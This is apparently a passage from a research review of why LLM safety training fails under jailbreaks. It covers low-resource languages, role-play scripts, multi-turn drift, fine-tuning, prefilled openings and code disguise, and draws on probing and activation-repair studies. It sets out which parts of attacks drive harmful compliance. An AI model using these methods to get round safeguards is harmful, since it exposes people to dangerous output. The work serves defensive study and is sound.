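| Response that has begun to comply | Normal under all, because the opening comes later | Normal under all, for the same reason | Persona change: moves away after the opening. Others: normal | Shallow alignment: low from the end of the opening. Others: no firm prediction |
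| Role-play | Failed recognition: weak. Others: normal | Weak under all | Persona change: further away when the model complies. Others: distance doesn't matter | Shallow alignment: low after the first few tokens. Others: no firm prediction |
| Drift in a long conversation | Failed recognition: fades over the turns. Others: steady | Shallow alignment: recovers at each new turn. Others: fades | Persona change: drifts before the first harmful answer. Others: drift doesn't matter | Shallow alignment: high at the start of every turn. Others: no firm prediction |
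| Harmless fine-tuning | Failed recognition: weak. Others: normal | Weak, or outweighed, under all | Persona change: the default itself moves. Others: normal | Shallow alignment: falls mainly at the first tokens. Erosion: can fall anywhere. Others: no firm prediction |

The refusal signal is the least useful for telling the explanations apart, because nearly all of them predict that it will be weak when a model complies. Harm recognition and the persona measure are more useful. The two-way account makes no prediction for any cell because it concerns training.

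### Evidence on the five failures

Researchers disagree most openly about why safety training fails in languages with little training data. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the languages most common on the web, but 43.9% in the least common, such as Swahili and Khmer. A harmfulness direction computed from the common languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the least common ones, and adding it to the models' activations restored many refusals. They concluded that the models represent the harmfulness of these requests, but that this representation fails to trigger a refusal.

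Some of their evidence supports the opposite conclusion. Harmful requests in rare languages had lower harm scores, and it took a larger amount of the direction to bring refusals to their peak. Adding the direction also supplies the signal that would be missing if the model had failed to recognize the harm. The recovery therefore suggests that a strong enough harm signal still leads to refusal in these languages, which is evidence against a broken execution step.

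The separation between harmful and harmless requests also looks less impressive on harder examples. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained probes on English prompts and tested them in nine other languages. They measured the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, for which guessing gives 0.5. These are some of the results for Qwen 2.5 7B:

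| Language | Harmless prompts on unrelated subjects | Harmless prompts that sound harmful |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

A second model showed much the same pattern. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese translations were of similar measured quality, but only Telugu showed a large drop, which is evidence against the explanation that poor machine translation blurred the difference between the prompts. The model tended to do worse in languages it splits into more tokens per word, though nine languages are too few to establish the cause.

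Two doubts remain about this study. The probes use activations at the last token of the prompt, which Zhao and colleagues found reflect the coming response more than the prompt's harmfulness. The paper also describes both halves of its harder test as safe requests, which is probably a mistake, since the test set it drew on contains unsafe ones. Overall, models still seem to recognize harm in rare languages, but less well.

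A model may produce less harmful output in a lower-resource language because it lacks the ability to understand or answer the request, rather than because its safeguards work. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four smaller models produced harmful output 64.3% of the time in English and 52.7% of the time across four lower-resource languages. They didn't refuse more often in those languages, but more of their answers were unusable. On requests that the models understood, the rates of harmful output were similar (67.9% against 71.0%).

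For role-play, the evidence favours failed execution. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same form, then measured how much of the difference between their activations remained when both were placed inside a role-play script. A score of 1 means the difference was as strong as without the script. When role-play overturned a refusal, the late-layer scores in three models were 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the response. When the model still refused, the scores at the start of the response were 0.26 to 0.30. In most of the models, the comparison also removed the system message, but Gemma, which doesn't use one, showed the same pattern.

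The same study gives some evidence against persona change. The researchers divided each script into a persona, a fictional scenario, and closing instructions about the task. Adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4. However, there was less room for an increase by then, and a scenario can also change a model's character. Measurements on the Assistant Axis would therefore be a better test.

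Long conversations also seem to leave harm recognition largely in place. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that harmfulness became easier to separate from harmlessness as a conversation went on, while attack success was associated with changes in partly distinct representations related to refusal. The representation of harm also shifted, so directions computed from single prompts often fitted later turns poorly. A researcher who used such a direction throughout might mistake this shift for a loss of recognition.

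Shallow alignment doesn't easily explain gradual drift, because safety training acts most strongly at the start of a response, and each turn starts a new one. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) found that conversations ended with similar harm scores however safe the first turn was. First-turn safety did predict the safety of the conversation in a regression in the same paper, but a firm refusal in the first turn is weak evidence about what comes later.

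Like other harmless fine-tuning, training a model to reason can make it more harmful. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that a model's harmfulness score rose from 16.7 to 60.4 after it learned to reason. Later safety training lowered the score again, but training two models on direct refusals also lowered their reasoning accuracy by about 15 percentage points. These results fit erosion but don't rule out a change of persona. Measuring models on the Assistant Axis before and after harmless fine-tuning would help distinguish the two explanations, because only a change of persona should move a model's default position on the axis.

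### Comparing classes of attack in one model

Researchers can also compare many attacks on the same model. If the attacks share a mechanism, findings about one class of attack should apply to others.

Ball and colleagues took this approach with 25 attack types and 352 harmful requests. The activation changes from different attack types had cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. This fits their finding that subtracting one type's change also blocks attacks of other types. Even subtracting the change caused by optimized gibberish blocked attacks written in ordinary language.

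They suspected that the shared component was a loss of harm recognition. Most successful attacks did lower the harm reading at the end of the request, but larger drops didn't consistently go with higher success rates. Attacks that bury the request among other writing tasks lowered the reading most, yet one of them worked only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. A role-play attack that worked 97% of the time on Qwen 14B lowered the reading relatively little.

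A simpler possibility is that the shared component reflects whether the model is about to answer or refuse. Each vector is roughly the difference between a request that the model is about to answer and the same request when it is about to refuse, so every vector will include that difference in outcome, whatever the attack. Subtracting it could restore refusal without revealing how the attack works.

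Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes on five open-weight models to predict from the prompt's last token whether an attack would succeed. When the training data included every attack type, the probes were over 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two.

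Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attack types and left each out of the probes' training in turn. Mean accuracy on the missing type was typically below 70%, and often worse than guessing. The exception was a Ministral model, which they describe as having no safety fine-tuning. Steering with the probes raised or lowered harmful compliance, so the probes detected features that affect behaviour. They concluded that different attacks exploit different features.

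Another possible explanation for the failure to transfer is that the probes identified the type of attack and predicted its usual outcome, which would not help with a new type. A probe could do well this way because success rates varied widely between attack types. In Llama 3.1 8B, the median was 4% and the maximum was 40%. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that a universal feature might also exist in a form that their probes can't detect.

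The two sets of results are compatible if attacks affect the model in different ways at first but lead to the same last step, in which the model commits to answering. Subtracting a vector could work across attack types by acting on that shared step, while a probe trained on a few types may learn features specific to their earlier steps.

Later work gives some support to the idea that attacks get past safety training by several routes. Chua and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to link its harm and refusal signals, which helped much more against some attacks than others. Success rates fell from 47.0% to 6.0% for repeatedly reworded requests and from 65.5% to 1.0% for persuasion, but only from 35.0% to 29.0% for requests disguised as code. The code disguise had left almost no harm signal for the training to strengthen. An expert's case study in *NeuroBreak* (2025) also found that some families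 of attack share a pathway and that rewritten instructions use a different one, although a single case study is weak evidence.

### Restoring one signal at a time

To find out which of these signals matters, researchers can restore one at a time in a failing run and see whether the refusal returns. For a direction v of length 1, this means replacing the activation h with

h′ = h + (r − ⟨h, v⟩) × v

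where ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's current position along v, and r is its position when the model refuses the plain request. Everything perpendicular to v stays the same.

Researchers could test each explanation with a different repair. They could raise the harmfulness signal at the end of the request, raise the refusal signal at the template, or move the activations back towards the assistant. Supplying the first words of a refusal would be a poor test, since this makes base models refuse too.

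The test needs two controls. A random change of the same size shows how often any disturbance brings refusals back. Making the same repair on harmless requests shows whether the model now refuses everything. Both controls fit into one score:

(repair − random change) on harmful requests − (repair − random change) on harmless requests

where each term is a refusal rate.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* comes closest to running this test, using responses that begin with an agreeable phrase the model didn't write. Without intervention, Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused at most 7% of the harmful requests. Adding the harm direction during the response restored 48% of refusals, compared with 14% for random directions. The figures for harmless requests were 12% and 3%, so the score is (48 − 14) − (12 − 3), or 25 percentage points. The next table compares the study's main interventions.

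| Change during the response | Refused | Control | Refused in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the first activation with the average for harmful prompts | 100% | Use the average for harmless prompts | 100% |
| Add the harm direction | 48% | Add a random direction | 14% |
| Add the full difference between refusing and complying runs | 74% | Add a random direction | 0% |
| Block early attention to the supplied opening | 24% | Block the same amount of attention elsewhere | 1% |

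The apparently perfect repair in the first row is not specific, because the control, which replaces the activation with a harmless one, works just as well. Adding the full difference between refusing and complying runs is much more specific, but it changes everything that differs between those runs, so it can't identify a single cause.

Timing also mattered. Adding the harm direction over the first half of the response restored 42% of refusals, about as many as adding it throughout, while adding it over the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength. The sensitive period therefore extends beyond the first token but is still early in the response, as shallow alignment would predict.

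The last row helps explain why the opening affects what follows so strongly. In the base model, which never had safety training, blocking attention to the opening also reduced harmful content, from 64% to 25%. So the effect comes mostly from the ordinary tendency to continue a text and doesn't require a special mechanism that suppresses refusal.

### How the test can mislead

Directions often overlap. If two directions have a cosine similarity of c, adding a units of one also adds a × c units of the other. Adding 10 units of the "selfish" direction in Llama 2 13B therefore adds 8.8 units of the refusal direction, whereas adding 10 units of Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction in Llama 2 adds only about 1. The harm direction in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* comes from the last token of the prompt, where harm and refusal usually occur together, so adding it may restore some of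 both.

Researchers can remove the overlap by subtracting c times the second direction from the first, but later layers may mix the two again. The choice of layer also matters. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) found that removing a harm direction cut refusals substantially at the layer where the harm signal rose fastest, but by only 5 to 8 percentage points at an early or a late layer. A repair may therefore fail only because it was applied at the wrong layer. Trying every layer and reporting the best result, however, can make a repair look more effective than it is. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) limits this risk by using one layer and token position for all its models.

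Refusal can also fail at more than one step. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes current models as "fail-open", meaning that the loss of one part is enough to produce compliance. If recognition and execution are both necessary, the repairs should have these effects:

| What failed | Restore only harm recognition | Restore only the refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Refuses | Refuses |
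| Execution | Answers | Refuses |
| Both | Answers | Refuses |

Restoring the refusal signal works in every row, so researchers can't tell from its success what went wrong. Restoring recognition is more informative if researchers raise it only to its normal level. A much stronger signal might cause a refusal even if the execution step is damaged, which makes the signal strength that Aziz and colleagues needed in rare languages hard to interpret.

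The same problem affects the role-play results. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* restored up to 100% of refusals by shifting the activations where the response starts, but it computed and tested the shift on the same requests. Related shifts also worked on new requests, but one raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. So these shifts partly make the models refuse more in general, which could restore refusals whatever had failed earlier.

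In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) made Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B harmful by removing the refusal direction from the weights, rewarding harmful answers, or fine-tuning on harmful examples. All three methods produced nearly the highest possible harm scores, but models that look equally unsafe can evidently need different repairs. Restoring the original refusal direction strongly repaired the models it had been removed from, partly repaired those rewarded for harmful answers, and had essentially no effect on those fine-tuned on harmful examples.

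The models trained with rewards could still judge whether harmful requests broke a safety policy about as well as the original models. Telling them to reflect on safety before answering lowered their harm scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 5.0 to 1.0 in Qwen and from 5.0 to 2.7 in Llama. In the fine-tuned models, reflection lowered Qwen's score only from 4.8 to 4.1 but Llama's from 4.9 to 2.5, so Kabir and Tiganj's claim that it barely affected these models is true only of Qwen. Fine-tuning had also cut Llama's accuracy in grade-school mathematics from 76.9% to 2.4%, so some of what looks like irreparable safety damage may be general damage. Because all this training was deliberately harmful, the results may not apply to harmless fine-tuning.

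### Can any result count against the two-way account?

If "objective" and "input" are defined loosely, the two-way account can explain almost any of these findings. Ball and colleagues found successful attacks that left the harm reading fairly high, and they suggest that either cause could explain this. Safety training might not have generalized well enough for the model's recognition of harm to trigger a refusal, or the objective of following instructions might have outweighed safety. But mismatched generalization can also easily explain a loss of recognition. Because the two-way account fits both results, neither is evidence for it.

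The word "input" can be applied just as broadly. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* combines attacks that a model resists individually, and attributes the combination's success to mismatched generalization on the grounds that safety training didn't cover it. That may be right, but if the only evidence that an input lies outside the training is that the model failed on it, every successful attack will confirm the explanation.

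Defenders can reply that one cause in training can lead to different failures inside the model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* supports this, since models with the same training can fail on different attacks.

This is a good reply, but if internal measurements can't be evidence against the account, they can't be evidence for it either. An intact harm signal during role-play, for example, doesn't confirm that objectives were competing. Evidence for the account has to come from experiments that change the training.

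*Mood Matters* (2026) is an example of such support. It found that models refuse partly because a request is phrased as a command, and identified an internal feature that responds to this phrasing. Amplifying the feature made models refuse harmful requests phrased in other ways. The paper traced this dependence on phrasing partly to a lack of variety in the training data, and adding more varied phrasing greatly reduced it. This tested mismatched generalization, because if the added variety hadn't helped, a gap in coverage would have been the wrong explanation.

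To test competing objectives in a similar way, researchers could train several copies of a model on the same safety examples but reward each copy to a different degree for following instructions. If a conflict between safety and following instructions causes role-play failures, those failures should become more common as the reward increases. Researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as a competing objective and which inputs the safety examples cover.

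### Other classifications of failure

Other researchers classify failures by where a weakness arises or by what would repair it. Peláez-González and colleagues add a lack of robustness as a third cause and group weaknesses by type of training text: general pretraining text, and the helpful and harmful examples used for alignment. Where the helpful and harmful examples overlap, training has to balance two goals. This classification links each weakness to data that developers could examine, but it doesn't predict what happens inside the model.

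Chua and colleagues' classification does make such predictions. It sorts attacks by whether they suppress the harm signal, the refusal signal or both, and helped explain why the group's training worked poorly against disguised code. Kabir and Tiganj instead classify damage to the weights as the loss of a local feature, a change of behaviour that leaves recognition mostly intact, or broad drift. Their scheme covers failures on plain requests, which the two-way account explains poorly, and suggests which models a narrow repair could fix.

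*When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) studies a different failure, in which a model keeps taking a normally safe action after the situation has changed. It separates models that misunderstand the change from those that understand it and persist anyway. Most of the failures were of the second kind, since ten of the eleven models passed every comprehension check. The other, Llama 3.1 8B, passed only 59%. The same distinction would be useful for harmful requests, because a model that hasn't understood a request can't be said to have recognized or missed the harm in it.

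Harmless answers also need to be sorted by why they are harmless. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* separates real refusals from answers that decline because of the language and from failed attempts at the task. An ordinary attack success rate counts all of these as safe, but a failed attempt may become a harmful answer once the model is more capable.
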